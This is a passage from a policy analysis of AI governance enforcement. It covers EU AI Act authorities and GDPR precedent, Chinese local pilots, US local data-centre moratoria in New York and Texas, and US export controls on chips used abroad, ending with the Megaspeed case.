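Naming an authority is also easier than staffing it. In 2025 the EU policy adviser Kai Zenner warned that many member states lacked the money and experts to enforce the Act, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*. In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that capacity was still a problem.

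The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a government that implements EU law late. It sends a formal notice, waits two months for a reply, issues a "reasoned opinion" and can then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which often takes years. Late implementation is routine. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* describes one batch of cases in which all 27 states received letters about the same pollution rules. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start proceedings over the AI Act.

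The delay has done less harm than it might have, because the largest part of the national authorities' work does not begin until December 2027. If several countries still have no working authority by then, nobody in those countries will be checking most high-risk systems.

### What happened under the GDPR

National authorities have enforced the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, since May 2018. Cross-border cases go through a "one-stop shop", led by the authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities concerned can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all of them sit, makes a binding ruling.

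Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads many of the largest cases. In three of them, all involving Meta, the other authorities thought its draft too lenient and the Board intervened:

| Case | Complaint or inquiry began | Final decision | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: what it told users about their data | December 2018 | September 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
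| Facebook: legal basis for personalised advertising | May 2018 | December 2022 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook: transfers of data to the United States | August 2020 | May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

These cases took between 33 and 55 months. The final fine was at least 4.5 times what Ireland had proposed in the WhatsApp case, and nearly six times what it had proposed in the case about Facebook's advertising. The Board could correct the amounts but could do little about the delay, because the other authorities can object only once the lead authority has produced a draft.

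Cases may cluster in one country because companies chose a lenient regulator, but companies also went to Ireland for its low corporate tax and English-speaking workforce. The gap between draft and final fines is better evidence of leniency, though it comes from disputed cases, which may not be typical. Ireland has also imposed more in fines than any other member state, and a regulator that expects an appeal has reason to work carefully.

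Other authorities have sometimes acted without the lead authority. In July 2023 Norway, which applies the GDPR without belonging to the EU, used an emergency procedure to ban Meta's personalised advertising for three months, and the Board later extended the ban across Europe. Italy acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. Italy could act on its own because OpenAI had no European establishment at the time and therefore no lead authority.

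From 2027, new procedural rules will require the lead authority to submit a draft within 15 months in most cases. The deadline should prevent another 55-month case, but it is still five times as long as the 90-day training run in the earlier examples.

The AI Act avoids part of this problem. It has no lead authority for the systems that member states supervise, so France can act against a recruitment tool sold in France even if the developer's home country does nothing. France must tell the other states and the Commission, which settles any dispute. But a company can still choose where to seek certification, because approval by an assessment body in one country is valid in all 27. If most certificates came from one small country, other governments would have reason to look at how that country checks applicants.

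The Commission is the only enforcer of the rules for general-purpose models, so companies cannot choose a lenient country. But no member state can take over if the Commission is slow, and a bottleneck could form there as it did at Ireland's data protection regulator under the GDPR.

### Local experiments under central control in China

China's central government often lets cities try a policy before it writes a national rule. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls this method "point to surface". In a passage quoted in Wu's *Techno-Federalism*, he explains that it lets local officials "develop models of their own", while top leaders decide which models spread. Shenzhen, for instance, became a special economic zone in 1980 and tried out market reforms that the centre later extended to other cities.

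AI policy has followed a similar path. In 2019 the science ministry began designating AI pilot zones, the first in Beijing, and planned to have about 20 by 2023. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted their own laws to promote the AI industry in 2022, when the country had no national AI statute.

The central government controls more tightly what models may say to the public. Under rules from 2023, a company must register a public chatbot with the national internet regulator and pass a security assessment. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. Local offices registered another 105 applications that year, all running on models that were already registered. Like the EU, China regulates the underlying models mainly from the centre and leaves more of the products built on them to local officials.

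Local policy experiments can mislead the central government. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang, whose 2021 paper Wu cites, studied 633 Chinese policy experiments since 1980. Most took place in areas richer than average, and local politicians put in extra effort and money during the trials. This made the policies look more effective than they were likely to be elsewhere, and the central government did not fully correct for it. Similarly, an AI inspection scheme that works in Shenzhen, which has many engineers, might fail in a poorer province.

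Local officials also have reasons to go easy on local companies. Their careers and budgets depend partly on growth, so an official who shuts down the city's most successful AI company hurts both, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Cities also favour their own companies with subsidies and public contracts. National rules have forbidden many such preferences since August 2024, but the central government has to rely largely on local governments to review their own policies.

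### Subsidised computing centres

In 2022 China's central government approved eight national computing hubs, several of them in western regions with cheap power. Local governments across the country then pursued the same goal by backing their own data centres, offering cheap land and electricity and, in some cities, vouchers towards the cost of computing time. Each gained investment and Beijing's approval, but none was responsible for how much was built nationally.

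Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of the new centres were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity and that Beijing was planning a national network to sell the surplus. Low use is an easily measured sign of failure, but it is not conclusive, because new centres take time to find customers and demand for AI computing has grown quickly since the report.

The waste can still be large. If a centre's costs are mostly fixed and customers use a quarter of its capacity, each chip-hour used costs about four times what it would at full use. Idle centres may also weaken the enforcement of AI rules, because a local government that needs tenants to justify its subsidy has little reason to ask what those tenants are training.

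The EU's problem, by contrast, is that its member states have been slow to commit to AI computing centres. The EU planned a €30 billion investment programme for seven large centres, but in late October 2026 the agency in charge extended the deadline for proposals because member states needed more time. This slowness is partly why Europe has so far avoided a glut of subsidised centres.

### Wu's case for industry as a third regulator

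Wu argues that China and the United States are moving towards the same fragmented way of governing AI from opposite starting points. The American government has taken on more national-security goals, but the Constitution limits its powers, so it leaves much of the work to states and companies. China is adding local discretion to a centralised system. Wu attributes this "partial convergence" to the technology industry, which has become a third regulator alongside central and local governments. He calls the arrangement "techno-federalism".

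Wu's evidence covers software, hardware and infrastructure. In software, both countries give developers and platforms considerable freedom, and some local governments treat corporate policies and industry standards as part of liability law. In hardware, chip companies are both targets and enforcers of national-security policy, and can take advantage of differences between jurisdictions. Data centres depend on local land and building rules. For China, he also discusses private companies that help automate the courts and platforms that act as local co-regulators.

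This is reasonable evidence that governments in both countries depend on companies, but much weaker evidence of convergence, which would require change over time. Chinese cities were testing national policies decades before modern AI, and Brandeis described American states as laboratories in 1932. Today's local experiments in both countries could be a long-standing practice applied to AI.

The experiments also work differently in the two countries. An American state can pass an AI law that the president opposes and keep it unless Congress or a court intervenes. In Heilmann's account, China's central leadership decides whether an experiment spreads. Wu calls the convergence partial because he accepts that Beijing keeps overall control, but for enforcement this difference matters more than the similarity.

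Chinese companies have little protection if the central government acts against them. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, days before it was due. The following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. A platform that polices its users for the state does regulatory work, but it does not have the kind of power that California has.

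Europe also gives industry a part in regulation. Companies helped draft a code of practice, since assessed by the Commission, that developers of general-purpose models can use to demonstrate compliance. Yet the Omnibus has moved enforcement towards the centre. Industry involvement therefore does not have to lead to fragmentation, and Wu's explanation needs a further cause, such as the limits on federal power in the United States.

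Wu also contrasts the uncertainty of AI rules with the "clean divisions of authority" of traditional federalism. The American disputes over nuclear plants, airbags and truck drivers' breaks suggest that those divisions were never very clean. The thesis holds up better if narrowed to the claim that both governments need companies' information and cooperation to enforce AI rules, whatever the relation between central and local authorities.

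### Choosing who enforces

Central enforcement works best when there are few companies to supervise and each check is difficult. Suppose a central office needs ten specialists for three months to evaluate an advanced model. If 27 national authorities each did the same evaluation, they would need 270 specialists, and the developer would have to provide access 27 times. A central office also treats every developer alike. But if it lacks the staff or cannot get access to the model, the whole territory goes without enforcement.

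The case for local enforcement is stronger when a rule applies to many users. If 50,000 employers use AI to rank job applicants and one inspector can check 50 of them a year, checking them all annually would take 1,000 inspectors. The AI Office is too small to do this, and local inspectors already know the language, the employers and the labour law. Some countries will not hire enough inspectors, so workers' protection will depend partly on where they live.

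By this reasoning, the centre should enforce the reporting rule. For the identity rule, the centre should supervise the largest services and local authorities should check smaller ones.

Whichever level takes the lead, another authority should be able to step in after a fixed deadline. The GDPR's emergency procedure gave Norway a limited way to do this, but the AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

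## Cities, counties and grid operators: control over where data centres are built

American cities and counties can often decide whether a company may build a data centre, even though they have no defined role in enforcing AI law of the kind the EU's AI Act gives national officials. Local governments' power is greatest before construction starts and shrinks quickly once the data centre is running.

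### What local bodies can see and stop

| Body | What it can do | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| City or county | Refuse a building through zoning (rules on land use) or permits, cap its size, attach conditions | Location, size, expected noise and power use |
| Water utility | Limit the supply or charge more for it | Water use and type of cooling |
| Grid operator | Delay or refuse a connection | Power demand and, if it asks, ownership |
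| Local or state tax authority | Withhold tax relief | Investment and jobs promised |

None of these bodies can inspect a model. A building inspector can check the wiring and count the server racks, but cannot tell from this whether a tenant is training a model or serving customers. The tenant can also change without anyone applying for a new permit.

A local government's power to refuse a data centre depends on having suitable rules in place. Aurora, Illinois, had no category for data centres in its zoning code, so for years it approved them as warehouses, without a public hearing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026). Other places have set specific limits, such as Groton, Connecticut, which bans data centres larger than 12,500 square feet, according to *Local Interventions*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter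 controls.

### The moratoria and votes of 2026

By August 2026 the National League of Cities, which represents local governments, had found at least 76 cities, counties and towns that had tried to impose a moratorium or ban on data centres, and most had succeeded. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that three of them had permanent bans: Marshall County in Indiana, Monterey Park in California and St. Charles in Missouri. The League also found 28 local governments with new ordinances on data centres and four cities that had negotiated development agreements.

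The League's count is almost certainly too low. A Georgia Tech tracker listed almost 40 local moratoria in Georgia alone, and the news outlet Carolina Journal counted more than 30 in North Carolina since February. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* cites another tracker with at least 100 adopted nationwide. Aton (2026) notes in *Coming to a county near you* that most are pauses while officials write permanent standards.

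Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres in 13 states during 2026. Voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

"Tighter control" covers very different measures. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found that the most common type was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, and that some measures lasted only 180 days. At the strict end, a Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

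The lopsided result probably overstates national opposition, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have organised. But opposition extends beyond those places. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which six in ten adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area.

### New York's order

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order 62, the country's first statewide moratorium on data centres. The order pauses state environmental permits for data centres that would draw at least 50 megawatts. Hochul presented it as a one-year pause, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that it lasts until the state completes an environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline. State officials must hold a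 technical conference by 31 December and publish proposals on grid connections by 12 February 2027. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that requests totalling nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting for a grid connection in May.

In June the state legislature had passed a broader bill, with a moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more. The bill would also require data centres to produce their own energy, some of it renewable, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). The order took effect in the bill's place, but the bill could still become law. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reported on 23 November that Hochul had not acted on the moratorium bill and had until the end of the year to decide.

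These megawatt limits correspond poorly to the training thresholds in AI laws. If each H100, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the 32,000 chips that can reach 10^26 operations in 90 days need about 45 megawatts, which is below the limit in Hochul's order but above the one in the bill. A site capped at 25 megawatts could hold about 18,000 H100s and finish the same run in about 160 days. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so a fixed megawatt limit will exclude fewer of these runs over time.

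### The Texas pause

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered the Public Utility Commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to halt new grid connections for data centres until the state had audited every project in the queue. Large customers had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). The state's record demand, set in July, was 91 gigawatts (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026). Requests for data centres alone therefore came to more than four times that record, though developers may never build many of these projects.

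Abbott wanted to know each project's finances, power and water use, effects on neighbours, and owners. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects that failed to answer could lose access to the grid. The threat seems to have worked. The state had previously struggled to find out how much water data centres used, but by early December 95 per cent of the projects in the audit had responded to a survey of more than 250 questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

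ERCOT also asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers. By 3 December, only six projects had signalled they were willing. The request for exact coordinates may explain some of the reluctance, and ERCOT then asked only for the county instead. But publication was voluntary, whereas a project that refused to answer the survey could be left without power.

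The pause was harder to maintain than the survey. In September Abbott extended it to environmental permits, but in October campaigners noticed that the state's environmental agency was still approving some construction permits. In response, the agency shut down its electronic filing system and required paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency resumed normal permitting in November, before ERCOT had published any findings. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one early approval was an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January.

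### Ways round a local refusal

American local governments have only the powers their state gives them, so a developer's best defence against a county's restriction is often to argue that the county had no power to impose it. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed moratorium on data centres after a state senator wrote that they had no authority to adopt one and threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). A senator's letter has no legal force, but defending a lawsuit is expensive for a small county.

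Nearby Hill County did adopt a moratorium, the first by a Texas county. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes what followed. A developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally lack zoning power. The commissioners repealed the moratorium two weeks after adopting it. The developer dropped the case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, so no court ruled on the county's powers.

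Two other suits rest on different arguments. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer claims that it spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project after the county confirmed that its zoning allowed such a project. If a court agrees that the developer has vested rights, which later rules cannot remove, the county's moratorium will not apply to it. In Imperial County, California, a developer argues that an emergency moratorium requires an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, not just unpopularity.

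A state can also overrule a local government that wants a data centre. A Georgia bill listed in the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) would have barred all local governments in the state from permitting data centres until December 2028.

Some developers can avoid a city's or grid operator's authority by building just outside city limits or generating their own power. About 50 Texas counties are outside ERCOT's region, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that projects there, or projects with their own power and no grid connection, might escape the August order. But generating power on site can bring in another regulator, because a gas plant needs an air permit. From September, Abbott's pause also covered those permits.

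### Whether projects move or stop

Both supporters and opponents of data centres claim that blocked projects go elsewhere. In North Carolina, state representatives David Willis and Jeff McNeely argued, without giving figures, that anything their state refused would be built in Virginia or overseas. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it still affected the air and water of the same people. This claim is more specific, but one case cannot show how often projects move.

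Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank in North Carolina, doubts that local moratoria have much effect. Few places have enough electricity, transmission lines, water and land for a large data centre, so many of the towns that passed moratoria were unlikely to get one. Boise, Idaho, for example, had no applications for very large data centres when it banned them in November. A moratorium that blocks no projects also displaces none, so the number of moratoria is a poor guide to how much computing capacity they have stopped or displaced.

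To estimate a moratorium's effect properly, researchers could track the individual projects that were awaiting approval when it began, record which ones their developers cancelled, delayed or moved elsewhere, and compare them with similar projects in places with no moratorium. The ownership records from the Texas audit would help, because a developer can resubmit a project under a new company name. For now, the claim that projects move elsewhere is plausible for good sites near a border but unproven for other sites.

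### A bargain over 50 megawatts

Many local governments would rather negotiate with data centre developers than refuse them. New York Governor Kathy Hochul's administration suggests that a host community should receive $1 million in benefits for each megawatt of a data centre's power demand. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million for one project, which would cover only 15 megawatts at New York's suggested rate. The St. Louis deal includes money for transport and digital inclusion, along with targets for hiring and wages.

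At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 50-megawatt site holds about 36,000 H100s. The chips cost about $900 million at $25,000 each, so the $50 million payment is less than 6 per cent of the cost of the chips alone. If the operator rents out every chip at $2 an hour each, it takes in about $1.7 million a day and recovers the $50 million in 29 days. If running costs take half of that income, recovering the payment takes about two months.

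A city that can delay the site for a year might therefore be able to ask for more than $50 million, although the delay would also postpone the developer's spending. But the developer has little reason to pay if the next county would approve the same building a month later and ask for nothing.

A court can also strike down a payment that a city imposes as a permit condition. In a series of cases from 1987 to 2024, the US Supreme Court held that when a government demands land or money in return for a building permit, the demand must be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportionate to them. A flat rate per megawatt could fail that test if the city cannot show what the money is for. A voluntary agreement with the developer is usually safer.

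### Adding a chip report to the permit

The same city could add a condition to its agreement requiring the operator to report, within 30 days of opening, how many chips of each type it has installed, and to report again whenever the total changes by more than 10%. Reporting would cost very little compared with a $50 million payment, so few developers would build elsewhere to avoid the expense.

A state office could make better use of the chip reports than a city clerk, who could do little with them. New York's new digital governance office is due to receive developers' reports of serious AI safety incidents, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). If the chip reports went there too, its staff could work out that 36,000 H100s can reach 10^26 operations in about 80 days. They would then know which operators to ask about large training runs, but not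 whether a run had taken place or who the tenant was.

Confidentiality is likely to cause more trouble than cost. The Texas survey suggests that developers will give a regulator information they refuse to publish, at least when their grid connection depends on it. State public-records laws can require a city to release documents it holds to anyone who asks, unless a trade-secret exemption applies. Filing directly with a state or federal agency that has clear confidentiality rules would reduce this problem.

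The city's legal authority is also uncertain. The city can probably justify asking about chips if the answers help it plan for electricity, cooling and noise. It would find it harder to defend a condition meant to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI, which is not a normal purpose of zoning. As in the 1983 case on California's nuclear plants, the outcome could depend on the reason the city gives. A state legislature that wanted more data centres could also forbid cities to ask about chips.

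No federal AI statute currently prevents cities and counties from controlling where data centres are built, and the White House's March framework would have left zoning to the states. But a city that tried to limit what a data centre's tenant could train would be regulating AI development, and Congress might well preempt that even if it left ordinary siting rules in place.

These conditions would also miss most existing data centres, whose owners already have their permits. A city could add the requirement when an owner applies to expand, but the owner may not need new approval to replace old chips with faster ones in the same building. Chip reports in local agreements could therefore give a state office useful early information about new sites, but they could not replace a reporting rule that applies to every operator.

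A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in March would use control over siting much more bluntly, by halting all new data centre construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The halt would create pressure for such a law, but it would block new data centres for hospitals and banks as well as those that train frontier models.

### Local consent and national need

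The case for local consent follows Oates's reasoning about local pollution, because residents live with the noise and share the water supply. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, also thinks local communities are best placed to weigh the benefits and drawbacks. A developer that has reached an agreement with its neighbours is also less likely to face a referendum or a lawsuit halfway through construction.

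However, some effects of a data centre cross local borders. AI Now points out that a data centre in one town can raise electricity bills throughout the utility's service area, so the town that receives the payment may be passing costs to others that had no vote. It concludes that a national moratorium is needed while governments write common rules.

Supporters of more data centres use the same mismatch to argue the opposite. The benefits of computing capacity spread across the country while much of the nuisance stays local, so every town may have good reason to refuse a project that the country needs. President Trump has said that communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor". Willis and McNeely added a security argument, warning that Americans' data could end up in China.

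That argument would be stronger with evidence that local refusals have caused a national shortage. About a hundred moratoria cover a small fraction of the country's thousands of cities and counties, and many are in places that developers were unlikely to choose. A large state's decisions matter far more. Texas had about 427 gigawatts of data centre requests in its queue, compared with 12 in New York's, so its governor's letter affected more planned capacity than all the town votes in Ohio are likely to. But good sites are scarce, and a national shortage could develop if more of the towns that have them refuse data centres.

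States could set common standards and deadlines while leaving each community to negotiate its own terms. Illinois has been trying to do this. A 638-page bill on data centres' energy and water use failed in the spring, and in the autumn its Senate sponsor filed a 48-page alternative based on community agreements and annual payments to host towns. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) reports that talks broke down again and that negotiators hoped to have new wording by 18 December.

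The design of local limits may matter as much for AI rules as the number of limits. A cap of 25 megawatts encourages developers to build several small sites instead of one large one. Neighbours may prefer this, but it makes a large training run harder to detect.

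## Enforcing chip rules on foreign soil

The US government has no right to inspect data centers in Malaysia or Singapore, where Chinese developers have rented American chips. It tries to control those chips through the companies that sell, ship and run them, because most of those companies want to buy more chips.

### How a rule follows a chip abroad

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an Nvidia chip, another Taiwanese company builds it into a server, and a Singaporean operator buys the server for a data centre in Malaysia. The goods never enter the United States, yet American export rules can apply at every stage.

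The United States' legal claim over chips abroad starts with their origin. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, the rules cover American goods, anything that leaves the United States, and foreign goods with at least 25 per cent American content (10 per cent for countries under sanctions). They also cover some goods with no American content. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can control an item made entirely abroad because its makers used American design software or American-designed equipment. Nvidia's chips qualify easily, and they stay covered after a foreign company builds them into a server.

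The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, can then require a licence for exports to a particular destination. How BIS treats licence applications matters as much as the requirement. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a presumption of denial for most advanced chips going to China and a presumption of approval for the United Arab Emirates.

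BIS can also blacklist a buyer by adding it to the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to send it anything under US export control, and BIS usually refuses. But a list of names is easy to get round. The United States blacklisted Inspur, China's largest server maker, in 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that some of the six had helped Inspur bypass the original listing.

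Customer checks are meant to catch buyers who are not on any list. Under export law, a seller "knows" about a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of one, so choosing not to ask is no defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out checks for chip factories and for the companies that package and test chips. Without such checks, a Chinese designer could use a front company to order advanced chips of its own design from a foreign factory.

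The last method is to restrict how the buyer uses the chip after the sale. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer that needs its approval, even if the chip stays in the same rack.

### The terms of the November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 combines most of these methods. Sellers need a licence if they know a data centre will exceed the limit of 12,000,000 TPP for customers from listed countries. Besides China and Macau, the list covers more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore also counts as a customer from a listed country, because of its parent.

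The limit appears to apply to the combined total for all such customers at a site. Ten Chinese companies renting 80 H100s each would exceed it, although none of them would alone. BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources or workloads, even if only a digital network connects them. A developer that split 32,000 H100s among 43 sites would stay below the limit at each one. Using the chips for a single training run would probably make the sites linked, but it would be difficult to prove that any seller knew about it.

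The rule makes that proof easier by requiring sellers to look into their customers' customers. A server supplier has to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide these checks, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption moves much of the investigation from a small government agency to companies that can refuse a sale.

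Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the licence requirement can apply when a customer from an unlisted country trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. An operator may therefore have to ask its tenants about their own customers, which is close to what the identity rule requires of deployers.

BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because it considers chips sent there unusually likely to be diverted. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier reports each month which chips it shipped, how many, their TPP and who received them.

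Data centres that already supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman thinks it probably includes anything above 12,000,000 TPP.

The only exception is for systems that just rank or recommend products and content. It could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. But the exception does not cover any system that generates text, images, video or software, and an inspector could not distinguish the two kinds of system by reading an electricity meter. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also found a contradiction in the document. The rule exempts recommender systems if the supplier files a report, but the introduction implies that their operators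 will need a licence after 90 days.

The same document formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025. That rule sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and controlled the export of some models' parameters. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The new rule restricts fewer countries but regulates more of the chip rental business.

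BIS, which has to enforce the rule, described it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual origin as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. BIS may therefore not have been the agency that most wanted the rule.

### What a limit of 758 chips catches

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. A total of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equivalent to 758 H100s.

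At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, so they would need about ten and a half years to reach 10^26 operations. Newer chips at the limit would take about as long, because TPP already accounts for their speed. Only 334 of Nvidia's B200s are needed to pass the limit, but at the same precision they would also need about ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the time.

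| Cluster | TPP | Multiple of the limit | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| About 1,700 H100s | 26.9 million | 2.2 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 32,000 H100s | 507 million | 42 | 9 days | 90 days |
| 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 | 4 days | 36 days |

The Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy 1,700 H100s each year without a licence, according to National Law Review (2026). ByteDance planned to use a cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia.

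If BIS had wanted to stop only training runs that reach 10^26 operations within a year, it could have set the limit at about 125 million TPP. The lower limit suggests that it wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to computing power in general. A few hundred chips are enough to fine-tune a model, train a small one or serve a large one to customers. Even at 4 per cent of their peak speed, the 758 H100s could serve users about 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or 13 billion a day, from a model that needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token.

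Ansari found that the main AI laws impose no duties on inference. This export rule does restrict inference in practice, because its limit is the same whether a tenant trains models or runs them. The limit applies to the capacity rented, not to total use, so a Chinese company would exceed it by renting 1,000 H100s for a week but not by renting 700 for years.

The low limit makes enforcement harder because BIS will have to check far more sites and customers than it would under a limit aimed at the largest training runs. A site with 32,000 H100s is hard to overlook, but 758 H100s fit in 95 servers, which many ordinary data centres could hold.

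### Is renting out computing power an export?

BIS earlier advised that renting out computing capacity is not an export. The new rule tries to get around that advice by regulating the chip instead of the service. A seller who ships a chip abroad knowing that a data centre will rent it to a Chinese company has clearly exported a good, and export law has long restricted goods according to their intended use.

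Controlling chips that have already arrived is harder to justify. BIS relies on the concept of a transfer within a country, which American export rules already define to include a change in an item's use. On this view, an operator that switches its chips from serving a Malaysian bank to serving a Chinese developer has made a transfer. The objection is that the operator still has the chips and has sold only a service, and BIS had said it did not control such services.

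The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also reinterpreted one of its older rules. In October 2023, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted chips intended "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this phrase always covered data centres abroad if a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

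The two controls cover different customers. A Chinese tenant with 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s is below the new limit but has more than half the capacity, so the 2023 rule applies. A tenant with 10,000 of 100,000 chips has only a tenth of the capacity but is far above the new limit.

National Law Review ridicules the reinterpretation as a new prohibition applied retroactively. A company that BIS tried to punish for a rental in 2024 would have a strong defence, because American courts generally require the government to give fair notice of what it forbids, and BIS's own published advice suggested that such rentals were allowed.

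The rule for future rentals is easier to defend, but its legal basis is still uncertain. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, the bill BIS had backed to give it this power. Since 2024, American courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. However, Congress has exempted export-control decisions from much of the usual judicial review, so the question would probably reach a court only if a company contested a penalty, which few operators that depend on Nvidia's next chips will want to do.

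WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licences for existing data centres would lift. The stated consequence of not getting a licence is future export restrictions. As in the Malaysian example, that threat is effective mainly against operators that are expanding.

The rule's text also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not left the country. A Chinese company that lost access in Malaysia could seek computing capacity in Virginia, although American officials would at least have direct authority over the data centre's operator and its records.

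### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and major Nvidia customer, shows how slowly these powers can work. US officials began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted chips to China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS did not blacklist it until 23 November 2026, 17 months later.

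In between, the case moved from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that this happened after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce agents who had spent months on the case. The department replied that it had followed proper procedure. House Democrats have opened an investigation into whether outside influence affected its decisions.

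The blacklisting came only after a scandal. In late October the *Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He admitted to an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November, the day of the blacklisting. China has called the spying accusation groundless.

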